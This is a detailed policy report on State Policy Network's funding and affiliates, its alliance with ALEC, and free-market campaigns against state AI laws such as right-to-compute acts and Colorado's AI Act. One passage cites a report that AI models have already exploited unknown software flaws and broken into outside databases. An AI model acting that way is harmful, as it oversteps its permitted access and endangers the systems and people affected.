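# State Policy Network and free-market opposition to state AI regulation

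## What State Policy Network is, who funds it and how its members coordinate

State Policy Network (SPN) is a nonprofit organisation in Arlington, Virginia, that funds, trains and connects free-market think tanks in all fifty US states. The think tanks press their state legislatures for lower taxes, school choice, weaker public-sector unions and lighter regulation. As states have begun to pass laws on artificial intelligence (AI), some of the think tanks have also taken up the subject, mostly to argue that existing law is enough. Whether they reached that position independently or as part of a national campaign depends on how the network works and who funds it.

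State Policy Network (SPN) traces its origin to the Madison Group, a loose circle of state think tanks and their supporters named after the Washington hotel where they met in 1986. Accounts differ on whether President Reagan or Thomas Roe, a South Carolina building-supplies businessman and trustee of the conservative Heritage Foundation in Washington, first proposed a think tank like Heritage in every state. Roe acted on the idea and founded SPN as a formal charity in 1992, when only 12 such state think tanks existed. For some years SPN did little more than hold meetings and give advice. In September 1998 the board replaced itself with a transitional board that was to build a larger organization. Tracie Sharp, who had helped set up think tanks in Washington state and Oregon, became president in January 2000.

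Sharp stayed for 25 years. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reports that the network grew from 22 state groups to more than 62 under Sharp. In August 2025 the network named Christopher Dauer, until then chief operating officer of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, as its next president (State Policy Network, 2025). Sharp remains as an adviser.

### Members and services

SPN now has 64 affiliates, the independent state think tanks that form its core. It also has more than 100 national partners, which are nonprofits that work nationwide. Older documents call these partners "associate members", and in 2013 they included Heritage and the libertarian Cato Institute.

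Think tanks can join State Policy Network (SPN) only by invitation, according to its *Join the Network*. A committee vets each group, and SPN decides each January whether to invite it back. An affiliate must be a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, work mostly on free-market state policy, have its own active board and raise some of its money in its home state. In its general description of membership, SPN says affiliates must accept no government money, but in its detailed criteria it says only that it will probably refuse a group that gets more than 10% of its budget from government.

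In return, affiliates get mostly practical help. State Policy Network's *Policy Solutions* offers grants for particular campaigns, advice on messaging and media, coaching in dealing with legislatures, and working groups in which staff from different states share information. Its three policy headings are fiscal and regulatory policy, schools, and energy and the environment; technology does not have its own heading. SPN also trains new chief executives and fundraisers. It encourages affiliates to surround themselves with what it calls "Durable Freedom Infrastructure": a litigation centre, a news outlet, a leadership academy, opinion research, and sister organisations that can do the political work a charity cannot.

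The whole network meets once a year. By State Policy Network's count, more than 1,600 people from nearly 600 organisations attended the August 2025 meeting in New Orleans, where AI was on the agenda alongside school choice, nicotine and bitcoin. The 2026 meeting in Orlando included a session on the promise of data centres. The economist Vance Ginn told the audience that "the legal system already exists" to deal with data centres and that new laws and taxes were unnecessary (Buis 2026, *Experts on Data Centers, Media Strategy, Research Speak at SPN Meeting*). A coalitions manager from the Goldwater Institute, the network's Arizona affiliate, sat on the same panel.

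SPN itself runs one programme that bears directly on who should regulate AI, the Center for Practical Federalism, which teaches state and local officials to use their lawful powers against what SPN regards as federal overreach. Its staff track informal guidance from federal agencies, some of which they consider illegal, and publish a scorecard of how exposed each state is to pressure from those agencies. State Policy Network's *Center for Practical Federalism* also describes an online magazine, *American Habits*, about what local government can achieve. The programme's defence of state powers is in tension with some free-market groups' wish for Congress to override state AI laws.

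### The money

SPN's revenue more than tripled from $7.5 million in 2013 to $25.2 million in 2024, after reaching $27.1 million in 2023, according to the tax returns collected in Siviq's *State Policy Network*. (The figure of about $8 million sometimes given for 2013 is from 2012.) SPN's 2024 annual report (State Policy Network, 2025) attributes 78% of that year's revenue to foundations, 16% to individuals and 1%, or $283,700, to companies. SPN spent a third of its budget on policy campaigns across several states, a quarter on what it calls Durable Freedom Infrastructure and 12% on federalism.

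The affiliates together are far larger than the organisation that connects them. The Center for Media and Democracy's *Revenue for the State Policy Network and Its Affiliates Increased 77%* (2025) puts their combined revenue at $270 million, based on tax filings mostly for 2023. The Center is a liberal watchdog and a long-standing critic of SPN, but the numbers come from public returns. Part of the 77% rise since its 2022 report came from one couple's gift of $23.3 million in securities to endow a legal centre at the Goldwater Institute.

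SPN's own grants are small by comparison. In 2024 it gave $3.2 million to 46 organisations, a little over 1% of the network's combined revenue, and recorded every grant as general operating support. The Libertas Institute in Utah received $155,000, having raised $14 million the year before. The Texas Public Policy Foundation received $25,000 and had raised $24 million. Losing SPN's money would barely affect affiliates of that size, but a grant may matter a good deal more to a small think tank such as Montana's Frontier Institute, which received $40,000.

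Much of SPN's own money has come through DonorsTrust, a charity for conservative and libertarian donors that runs a donor-advised fund. A donor pays into an account there, takes the tax deduction, and recommends which nonprofits should receive the money. DonorsTrust then makes the grant in its own name. Public records show payments into and out of the fund but don't link them, and the donor can stay anonymous even to the recipient. Giving through a fund like this also helps a charity that depends on a few rich donors keep its status as a publicly supported organisation, which it could lose if they gave directly.

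In February 2013 the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that SPN had received $10 million from DonorsTrust in five years. In 2011 DonorsTrust gave nearly $2 million, about 40% of SPN's revenue. DonorsTrust's president at the time, Whitney Ball, sat on SPN's board, and its current chief executive, Lawson Bader, became SPN's chairman in January 2025. Kindora's *State Policy Network*, a database that matches grants from tax records, attributes about $29 million to DonorsTrust over the years, more than to any other funder, though Kindora cautions that some matches are approximate. On the left, the Tides Foundation also runs donor-advised funds, and the Center for Public Integrity disclosed that it had itself taken money from Tides.

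Technology and telecom companies appear among SPN's past donors. *SPN Funding*, a page on the Center for Media and Democracy's wiki SourceWatch, reproduces a 2010 donor list that places Microsoft and AT&T in the $25,000 to $99,000 range and Verizon, Comcast and Time Warner Cable in the $5,000 to $24,000 range. Together, the five gave between $65,000 and $270,000. Microsoft, Comcast and Time Warner Cable also sponsored SPN's 2013 annual meeting. *EXPOSED* (Wilce, 2013), a report for the same watchdog, adds Facebook, citing that meeting, but SourceWatch's list of the meeting's sponsors does not include Facebook. A sponsor list for the 2018 meeting contains none of these companies.

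These lists are old, the sums in them are modest, and they are not evidence that AI companies fund SPN's work today. The 2024 accounts leave little room for large corporate gifts made openly, but they do not rule out AI company funding, because a company or its founder could give through a foundation or a donor-advised fund without appearing in SPN's books.

### The partnership with ALEC

SPN's closest ally is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings state legislators together with companies and advocacy groups to draft model bills that legislators in several states can introduce with small changes. SPN is a member of ALEC, and ALEC joined SPN as an associate member. ALEC was one of SPN's smaller donors in 2010, and Wilce found that SPN sponsored ALEC's annual conference in 2011, 2012 and 2013, at a level that ALEC priced at $50,000 or more.

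In outline, an ALEC task force votes on a model bill and a legislator brings it to their home state. Staff at the local think tank affiliate then make the case for it by publishing a study of what it would do for the state, testifying at the hearing and getting newspaper coverage. The Center for Media and Democracy describes the affiliates' contribution as "academic legitimacy", a hostile phrase that fairly explains why a bill's sponsor would want a think tank to testify.

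The division is not strict, because think tanks also write model bills. The Goldwater Institute brought a batch of bills on public-sector unions to ALEC's spring 2012 conference. In 2011, DonorsTrust's sister fund gave ten state think tanks a total of $200,000 to attend ALEC meetings. The think tanks did not always side with the companies at ALEC meetings. When ALEC gave Sharp an award in 2009, the tribute credited SPN's members with helping to draft model bills and with killing some proposals from "rent-seeking" special interests, meaning firms that wanted favours from the state.

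This work included technology policy well before chatbots arrived. By 2013 Randolph May, president of the Free State Foundation, an SPN affiliate in Maryland, represented the whole network on ALEC's Communications and Technology Task Force. The task force worked out ALEC's positions on telecommunications and the internet. When AI bills began to reach statehouses, SPN and ALEC already had a routine for handling them.

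### Does SPN direct its affiliates?

Critics have long argued that the affiliates are not really independent. They tend not to distinguish between sharing donors, sharing texts and taking orders from headquarters. The published documents are good evidence that affiliates share donors and texts, but they contain almost nothing about orders.

The best-known documents came out in December 2013, when The Guardian, working with two American newspapers, published 40 grant proposals from SPN members in 34 states. The members had applied through SPN to the Searle Freedom Trust, a family foundation whose money came from the sweetener NutraSweet. They asked for money for campaigns to cut the pay and bargaining rights of state employees, expand school vouchers, lower income and sales taxes, and oppose limits on greenhouse gases. The Center for Media and Democracy drew attention to phrases such as "advancing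 model legislation" and "candidate briefings". The Guardian wrote that such activities "arguably cross the line into lobbying".

According to SourceWatch, the proposals then went to Stephen Moore, who was on the editorial board of The Wall Street Journal at the time and was asked to pick the best 20 and the worst 20. This looks like a competition, and SPN would hardly need 40 affiliates to write rival bids if it could simply tell them what to do. Still, competing for one foundation's money gives think tanks a strong reason to propose what that foundation likes.

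One record from Texas comes closer to showing central control. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's donor list for 2010, which it gave to the tax authorities and which became public by accident, names Sharp as the contact for two grants worth $495,000, from a "State Think Tank Fund" and a "Government Transparency Fund". SourceWatch concludes that SPN's president had large sums to hand out outside SPN's own accounts. That may be right, but the list names Sharp only as a contact and does not show who chose the recipient or on what terms.

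The evidence for shared texts is much firmer. In August and September 2009, while Congress was debating health reform, think tanks in nine states published versions of one paper, *The Prognosis for National Health Insurance*. The versions had long passages in common, and each had its own state in the title. Wilce found that eight of the nine think tanks received grants for health-policy work that year from DonorsTrust's sister fund, most of them for $10,000. Between January 2011 and September 2012, papers supporting right-to-work laws, which bar compulsory union fees, came out in Indiana, Minnesota, Ohio and Michigan under the same economist's name and with much of the same wording.

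Yet SPN's headquarters does not seem to have written either paper. A consulting firm produced the health study, reportedly with the Texas affiliate. Affiliates often adopt ideas from one another. The Texas affiliate began a campaign for criminal-justice reform in 2007, and within four years at least nine other think tanks had taken it up. Headquarters sometimes supplies the material itself. ProPublica's *The Conservative Playbook for Keeping Dark Money Dark* describes briefings that SPN gave its members on bills to make nonprofits name their donors, with tips on where to look for such clauses in other legislation. An SPN spokeswoman answered that the organisation was warning nonprofits of every political leaning, because the bills threatened the privacy of them all.

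State Policy Network says it "neither directs nor manages" its affiliates' work. Each affiliate has its own board, and SPN says it surveys affiliates to decide which services to offer them. Sharp told The New Yorker in 2013 that SPN was not a franchise and that members chose their own staff and priorities. This is believable for the larger affiliates, since a think tank with $24 million of its own has little reason to take instructions for $25,000. It is less convincing for the small ones. SPN can also decline to renew any affiliate's membership each January, although the documents contain no case of it doing so over a policy disagreement.

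SPN's other defence is that it does not lobby "regularly or extensively". A 501(c)(3) charity may lobby as long as this is not a substantial part of its activities. SPN's 2024 return supports its claim, with $155,000 in lobbying fees, about 0.7% of its spending. But the return is a poor guide to how much the whole network lobbies, because the legal limit applies to each organisation separately and the people who lobby legislators are mostly in the states. The Idaho Freedom Foundation had three registered lobbyists in 2013 and led the opposition to the governor's main bill of that session. Sister organisations under other sections of the tax code can lobby far more freely.

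An idea can spread through a network like this without anyone at State Policy Network's headquarters in Arlington ordering it. To spread, the "right to compute", a proposed legal right to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes, needed only an affiliate to champion it, a template for others to copy, and a yearly meeting where they could hear about it.

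## The free-market case for light-touch AI rules and the bills built on it

The right to compute grew out of a broader argument that SPN's affiliates and allies make against most laws written specifically for AI. They say that existing law already covers most of the harm people do with AI, that rules written before anyone knows the harms will be poorly suited to preventing them, and that compliance costs protect large firms from small rivals. They conclude that a state should have to justify each restriction before imposing it.

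### The argument step by step

The free-market case rests mostly on the claim that existing law already applies to AI. SPN's explainer on the subject is by Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, a Utah technology-policy group and SPN partner. They note that a driver who commits a traffic offence while following Google Maps has still committed it. They also cite a joint statement in which the Justice Department and three other federal agencies under President Biden explained how long-standing laws apply to automated decisions. They cite the Democratic attorneys general of Connecticut and Massachusetts as making the same point.

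ALEC's position in practice is that legislators should fill particular gaps in existing law as they find them. In *State AI Policy Toolkit*, ALEC's guide for legislators, Morabito (2026) recommends extending the laws on child sexual abuse material and revenge pornography to deepfakes, because their wording may not cover synthetic images. On discrimination, by contrast, ALEC's model bill only confirms that illegal conduct stays illegal whatever tool the offender uses. In July 2026 ALEC adopted a model bill on AI in mental health that contains a transparency requirement, a liability standard and protection for personal data. This gap-by-gap approach helps less when victims cannot see the harm, because a job applicant whom a model has screened out may never learn why.

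In *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), a journal article for the James Madison Institute, SPN's Florida affiliate, Barkley argues that a rule against harmful conduct will age better than a technical mandate that writes today's assumptions into law. Barkley's example is Biden's 2023 executive order, which attached duties to AI models above a set amount of computation. Morabito points to the internet, which grew enormously after Congress began regulating it lightly in 1996. The comparison shows that light regulation is compatible with fast growth, but it gives little evidence about the harm that came with that growth. In Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*, Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants AI rules, drew the opposite lesson from social media, arguing that lawmakers acted too late or not at all.

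Morabito writes that a law like Colorado's AI Act puts duties on the developer of a system, the vendor who sells it and every business that uses it. A large company can absorb the cost of the paperwork more easily than a start-up can. According to NHJournal, Keith Ammon, a Republican state representative in New Hampshire, told an audience that firms gain from such barriers: "If you can put barriers to entry among your competition, you're golden." This argument is much weaker against frontier AI laws, which put safety or disclosure duties only on developers of the most capable models. Barkley and Chinault concede that the best-known early attempt, California's vetoed SB 1047, set its thresholds to reach only the largest developers, but they argue that it would have set a precedent for regulating at any threshold.

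The free-market argument concludes in favor of permissionless innovation, the principle that new technology is allowed by default and anyone who wants to restrict it must make the case. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is among its most prominent advocates. He told Pluribus News that a right to compute "essentially reverses the burden of proof" on innovators, who become "innocent until proven guilty". How well this works depends on what counts as proof. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense when the harms are small, frequent and reversible, but it works badly for a rare catastrophe, because the proof would come only after the catastrophe had happened.

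### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana was the first state to enact a law based on this argument. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican senator who had earlier passed a law protecting Bitcoin miners from discriminatory rules, sponsored Senate Bill 212 (SB 212), and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April 2025. In the *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the Montana Legislature found that the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression also embody "a fundamental right to own and make use of technological tools".

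The operative section requires government actions that restrict people's ability to privately own or use computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) identifies this as strict scrutiny, the highest standard of review in constitutional law, which courts generally reserve for fundamental rights such as free speech. The government bears the burden of proof, which is very hard to meet.

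The definitions are broad. Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and infrastructure, and government actions range from statutes to local ordinances and permits. A compelling interest must be "of the highest order" and out of reach of any less restrictive measure. The act lists four examples:

- making AI-controlled critical infrastructure develop a risk management policy
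- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- preventing or ending common-law nuisances from data centres

The list is open-ended, so a state lawyer could argue for other interests.

The act places one duty on people who use AI. Anyone who deploys an AI system that controls critical infrastructure, even in part, must then write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. Montana law counts 22 kinds of facility as critical, including power plants and water systems. The duty applies only if the system makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. A plan prepared under federal rules satisfies the duty. The act names no agency to read the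 policy and sets no penalty for failing to write one.

The original bill would also have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed this requirement, probably in the Senate committee that amended the bill in February 2025, and the words "shutdown capabilities" now appear only as struck-out text in the title. Barkley and Chinault write that the leading laws often combine risk policies with human oversight requirements and that Montana's "does exactly this", but Montana's law has the risk policy without an oversight requirement.

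They also credit the act with broad bipartisan support. That was true in the Senate, which passed it 50–0, but the House vote was 61–38, with only three Democrats in favour, according to Olness and Dietrich's tracker, *Senate Bill 212* (2025).

### How a licence for large training runs would fare

Suppose a Montana agency with the necessary authority required a licence for every AI training run above a certain amount of computation, to stop anyone from training a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon.

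Under ordinary rational-basis review, a court would ask only whether the rule is rationally related to a legitimate aim. The challenger would have to show that it is not, and the agency would not need evidence that a large model had ever hurt anyone. Public safety is a legitimate aim and larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, so the court would almost certainly uphold the licence requirement.

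Under the Right to Compute Act, the agency would have to justify the licence first. Preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest, although the act does not list it. The preamble helps the agency because it acknowledges industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing may threaten public health and safety. Showing that the licence is "demonstrably necessary" would be harder, because the agency would need evidence and might have only forecasts. Showing that it is properly tailored would be harder still, because the threshold would catch a large but harmless weather model and miss a smaller model trained on pathogen data. A judge would also ask why safety tests before release were not enough. The licence would probably fail, but a duty to publish a safety plan would have a better chance because it would not stop anyone from training a model.

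Even this is uncertain, because the operative section is badly drafted. It refers to restrictions on computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A court could read this to mean that every such restriction infringes those rights, or that the test applies only to restrictions that do. On the second reading, the act would add little to the constitution.

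The act would hardly matter if the legislature itself passed the licence as a statute, because one legislature cannot bind the next by ordinary law. When two statutes conflict, the later and more specific one generally prevails, and lawmakers could exempt the licence from the act in a single sentence. The act's findings do not change this, because courts decide what the constitution means. A constitutional amendment would bind legislators until the state amended the constitution again, which is harder than passing a statute. The act therefore mainly constrains state agencies, counties and cities. Consistent with this, the Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025) is in the chapter of the state code on agency actions that affect private property.

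### From Montana to other statehouses

The right-to-compute idea had more than one source. Steve Cobb had moved to New Hampshire with the Free State Project, a libertarian migration campaign. He launched a right-to-compute website around early 2024 and wrote a model policy. Ammon took the idea from Cobb and proposed CACR 6, an amendment to the New Hampshire constitution. Montana's bill came from the Frontier Institute, the state's SPN affiliate. Tanner Avery of the institute called the bill partly a response to the wave of AI bills in other states.

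ALEC adopted its model *Right to Compute Act* in August 2025, four months after Montana's act became law. The model reproduces Montana's test and its four listed interests almost word for word but omits the duty to write a risk policy. Some other right-to-compute bills seem to draw on Montana's act rather than ALEC's model, although critics tend to treat ALEC as the source. LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), from a group that opposes state override of local rules, counts five such bills in four states and traces most of them to ALEC's model. But two of the five, CACR 6 and Ohio's House Bill 392, came before ALEC adopted the model, and South Carolina's bill includes the duty that ALEC dropped. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* also repeats an error in Montana's act, which cites an international AI standard as "ISO/IEC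 4200" instead of 42001. ALEC's model does not mention the standard.

Much of the promotion came from the same few organisations. Greg Lawson of the Buckeye Institute testified for the Ohio bill, and the Palmetto Promise Institute advocated South Carolina's. Abundance Institute staff wrote both SPN's explainer and the James Madison Institute's article, and one of them appeared with Ammon at an event held by the New Hampshire branch of Americans for Prosperity, a national free-market campaign group. Americans for Prosperity also supported Montana's bill, and its *AI Policy Reform Playbook* refers readers to ALEC's text. The groups again shared texts and staff, but nothing indicates that SPN's headquarters directed the promotion.

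The campaign has won little since Montana. Arizona passed a narrower law the same month, which stops local governments from restricting the computing power people use at home. In New Hampshire, the House killed CACR 6. Ammon then introduced an ordinary bill, HB 1124, and had an AI tool testify aloud for it. The bill cleared its House committee 15–0 and passed the House on a voice vote in March 2026. A Senate vote in May sent it to "interim study". It did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

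Ohio's bill got out of committee on 10 June 2026, but the full House had not passed it by mid-August, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392*. It will lapse unless it passes before the two-year session ends in December. It is stricter than Montana's act in one respect, since an operator's risk policy must conform to a recognised framework rather than just consider one. It is also more explicit about whom it binds, covering local governments and state agencies but expressly excluding the General Assembly from its definition of a state agency.

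South Carolina's H. 4657 went to committee in January 2026, and BillTrack50 shows no progress after that. LSSC did not count it or a similar Virginia bill among those moving in late April. Idaho's Senate Bill 1067 would have gone further than any of these. It would have barred the state and its local governments from passing or applying any law that got in the way of building, training or using AI. Americans for Prosperity recommends the bill as an example, but it never got past committee. In spring 2026, Idaho's governor signed a law on chatbots instead.

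### Utah's office and its regulatory sandbox

The other template that ALEC promotes relies more on administrators than on courts. Utah's SB 149, which passed unanimously in 2024, set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a "learning laboratory" in which officials and companies study particular uses of AI together. A company can ask for a regulatory mitigation agreement, a form of regulatory sandbox in which the state relaxes specified rules for a limited time, scope and number of users, and monitors the results. The law also required businesses to tell customers who asked that they were interacting with generative AI, and required members of licensed professions to disclose this without being asked.

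ALEC wrote a similar model act, with an advisory office under the attorney general. The office would list the existing rules that apply to AI and the ways state agencies use AI. The R Street Institute's *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy* recommends the model as an alternative to the laws that California and Colorado were considering or passing. Neither R Street's summary of the model nor ALEC's mentions a disclosure duty like Utah's.

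Morabito's evidence that the Utah approach works comes from mental health, which the office studied first, in summer 2024. The office's recommendations led to a 2025 law, HB 452, which Morabito praises for adding reasonable safeguards without limiting innovation. This is decent evidence that such an office can help legislators write a better rule. It doesn't show whether relaxing rules helped a useful product reach people safely, and Morabito gives no results from any of the agreements. The ALEC and R Street accounts also describe no role in the law for the Libertas Institute, SPN's Utah affiliate.

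Sandboxes also fit a little awkwardly with the claim that existing law is enough, since if a firm needs relief from existing law, some of that law probably suits AI badly. Americans for Prosperity answers that some existing regulation is outdated. That is plausible, but somebody then has to review the old rules and decide which to keep, and ALEC's model gives that work to the new office.

### Data centres and the question of who benefits

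Critics say a right to compute mostly helps large companies. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* compares these laws to right-to-work laws, which also use the language of individual freedom, and notes that they appeared just as Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI were spending billions on AI infrastructure.

The texts partly support this. Montana's definition of computational resources includes infrastructure, and Morabito lists data centres among the things the right protects. A county that wanted to pause data-centre construction would probably face the same test as a state that wanted to ban home servers, and the owner of a data centre can much more easily afford to sue. The threat to home users is mostly hypothetical. Barkley and Chinault imagine a family that needs special approval for its home server, but the nearest real proposal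 they cite is SB 1047, which would not have applied to such a family.

Advocates reply that the alternative is worse for small developers. Avery told Pluribus News that duties on developers could stifle start-ups and open-source models, and Ammon warned of "three giant companies controlling the whole space". Advocates can also point to the nuisance clause, which lets local governments act against noise or pollution that unreasonably interferes with neighbours' use of their land. The clause much less clearly covers higher electricity bills or a strained grid, two of the main complaints about data centres. Regulators could probably still charge data centres more for power, since a price does not in itself restrict computing, but a moratorium on building them would be hard to defend because it does.

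Free-market groups argue that data centres can benefit the places that host them. Avery expects construction work, permanent jobs that do not require long formal education, a stronger tax base and new customers to share the cost of modernising Montana's grid. Montalbano, writing for the Independence Institute, SPN's Colorado affiliate, largely blames the state for tight power supplies. Among other mandates, Colorado requires the utility Xcel to cut emissions by 80% by 2030, so Xcel must close plants that can run on demand, however fast electricity use grows. Montalbano also thinks the alarm about water use is out of proportion, and objects that a common figure of up to 5 million gallons a day mixes three different categories.

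Whether a data centre lowers or raises its neighbours' electricity bills depends largely on whether it pays for the power plants and lines built to serve it. Avery accepts this and makes the case conditional on "clear cost-allocation rules and regulatory safeguards". ALEC took a similar position in its July 2026 statement of principles, rejecting bans and moratoria but asking those who cause costs to bear them. Both positions are hard to reconcile with Vance Ginn's claim at SPN's 2026 meeting that data centres need no new laws.

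Montana has not yet tested the argument at scale. It had only about 15 small data centres in June 2026, according to the Montana Legislature's *Data Centers 101* (2026). A draft bill would put the state's Public Service Commission in charge of how utilities serve very large customers. News From The States reports that a conservation group and industrial power users support the draft. The utility NorthWestern Energy agrees that the commission should decide, but it already has its own proposal before the commission.

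Elsewhere, legislators have become less supportive of data centres. Bernard (2026), who tracks data-centre bills for an environmental justice group, found in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that about 11% of those in the 2026 legislatures offered new or larger incentives, down from 32% in an earlier count. In September 2026 the US House voted 417–3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data centres pay for grid upgrades (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, then blocked a quick vote in the Senate, saying the bill did not go far enough. Since there is broad agreement that data centres should cover their own costs, the sharper conflict is over whether a town or county may refuse them.

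## The fights over state AI bills and the case for state safety laws

Most of the AI bills that free-market groups fight in statehouses regulate software rather than data centers. The bills' sponsors point to inaction by Congress, which has outlawed sharing intimate deepfakes of people without their consent but has passed no general rules for AI. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after President Trump warned them not to in December 2025. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group that has opposed several of these bills, reports interest from both parties (CCIA (2026)).

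Supporters also argue that existing law offers a remedy too late, because someone must first be hurt, notice the harm and sue. After a disaster, the damages could exceed what the developer can pay.

Free-market groups want lawmakers to act on demonstrated harms, but a few companies hold much of the evidence of harm. This is the hardest argument for the groups to answer because it relies on their own standard. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a state may lock in bad policy by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting. They would require developers to disclose their safety practices and give government the means to check them. They add that some risks are no longer hypothetical, because models have already exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases.

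The argument about late remedies mainly supports rules on automated decisions about individuals, while the argument about information mainly supports frontier AI laws. Free-market groups have been much more successful at opposing the rules on automated decisions than the frontier AI laws.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" AI used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unintentional discrimination. Businesses using the systems also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact and tell the people affected.

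Local business groups objected first. Drea Modugno of the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill at its April 2024 hearing (Modugno (2024), in *SB24 205 Opposition Testimony*). After it passed, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce drafted line-by-line changes in *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024). One change would have redefined algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing anti-discrimination law, which would have written the existing-law argument into the statute.

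The Independence Institute, SPN's Colorado affiliate, organised the free-market side. In August 2025, as legislators met in special session, it sent them a letter, TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado's AI Law* (2025), with 20 signatories. The signatories included six think tanks from other states, among them the SPN affiliates Libertas, Buckeye and James Madison, as well as ALEC's sister organisation ALEC Action and two technology trade groups, NetChoice and CCIA. They wanted the law narrowed and delayed until August 2027. They said its vague definitions would cover everyday tools and its paperwork would burden small and mid-sized businesses most.

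Vanessa Rutledge of the Independence Institute warned that the law would "bury small developers and startups in red tape", according to *Tech policy coalition urges pause, changes to Colorado AI law* (2025) in Complete Colorado, which the institute publishes. The law exempted many businesses with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programme and the impact assessment, but only if they used a system largely as supplied, and it gave small developers no such exemption. Americans for Tax Reform's *Colorado Lawmakers Admit They Were Wrong on AI* objected to holding developers liable at all. The argument for developer liability is that an employer who buys a hiring tool usually can't inspect how it was trained and tested, so a duty on the buyer alone would leave out the developer, who is best placed to find bias.

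Consumer groups wanted to keep the act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) argued that it gave people important protections in decisions about their education, work, housing and health care, and blamed "intense lobbying efforts" for the pressure to repeal or delay it. But prominent Democrats also wanted changes. Polis had signed the act "with reservations". Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce it, told senators that an amending bill did not fix its problems and recommended delaying the act if they could not produce a better bill (Weiser, 2025, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*). In the special session, legislators postponed the act from February to 30 June 2026.

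Elon Musk's company xAI then sued in April 2026. It argued that the act violated the First Amendment by forcing it to alter its models' output to fit the state's idea of fairness, and that key terms were too vague. The Justice Department moved to join the case on equal protection grounds. It objected that the act made companies prevent unintended differences between groups such as races and sexes but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Rutledge (2025) had questioned the same exemption in an op-ed eight months earlier.

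The court has not ruled on either claim. On 27 April it approved an agreement between xAI and Weiser that suspended enforcement. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, xAI will ask for an injunction within 28 days of the state's final rules, and the same applies to any replacement law. Violations up to 14 days after the court decides on the injunction will go unpunished, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

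Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It drops the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), companies must still tell people when automated technology played a part in a consequential decision about them, and people the decision goes against can correct wrong personal data and in some cases have a human reconsider it. Many industries are exempt, and individuals cannot sue. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, complained before the bill became law that it was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements", Colorado Newsline reported.

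The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general finishes the rules in time, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. Draft rules came out in August, and the Colorado Attorney General's Office took comments until 26 October.

The free-market side got most of what it asked for in Colorado, but the Independence Institute probably wasn't decisive. Its letter came after Governor Polis and the attorney general had called for changes. The replacement bill closely followed a draft from a policy group that Polis had convened on the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's recommendation, according to Route Fifty's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law* (2026). The predictions of economic harm weren't tested in Colorado either. Rutledge presents the software company Palantir's departure as a warning come true in Complete Colorado's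 *Colorado legislature takes up rewrite of poorly crafted AI law* (2026), but Palantir left before the AI act had taken effect.

### Virginia, Texas and Connecticut

Virginia's HB 2094, a narrower version of Colorado's act, also required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but only where an AI system made a consequential decision by itself or was the principal basis for one. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March 2025. In his veto message he argued, much as free-market groups do, that existing laws already dealt with discrimination, privacy and misuse of data, and that the burden would fall hardest on start-ups without compliance departments. Supporters could answer that the bill's main purpose was to make someone check a system before using it, which those laws did not require.

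In Texas, Republican Representative Giovanni Capriglione first drafted a broad bill, HB 1709, with Colorado-style duties of care and impact assessments. After criticism from business and national free-market writers, he replaced it with HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. HB 149 prohibits building or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, to push people toward self-harm or crime, or to produce child sexual abuse material. A difference in outcomes between groups is not enough to prove intent. The law also sets up a regulatory sandbox of up to three years.

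An intent standard is much easier for a company to meet than a duty of care, because an honest company has little to document. It also doesn't cover the typical problem with hiring and lending software, a model that unintentionally picks up a bias from old data. In an op-ed, Rutledge recommended Texas's law to Colorado as one of the clearer examples to follow.

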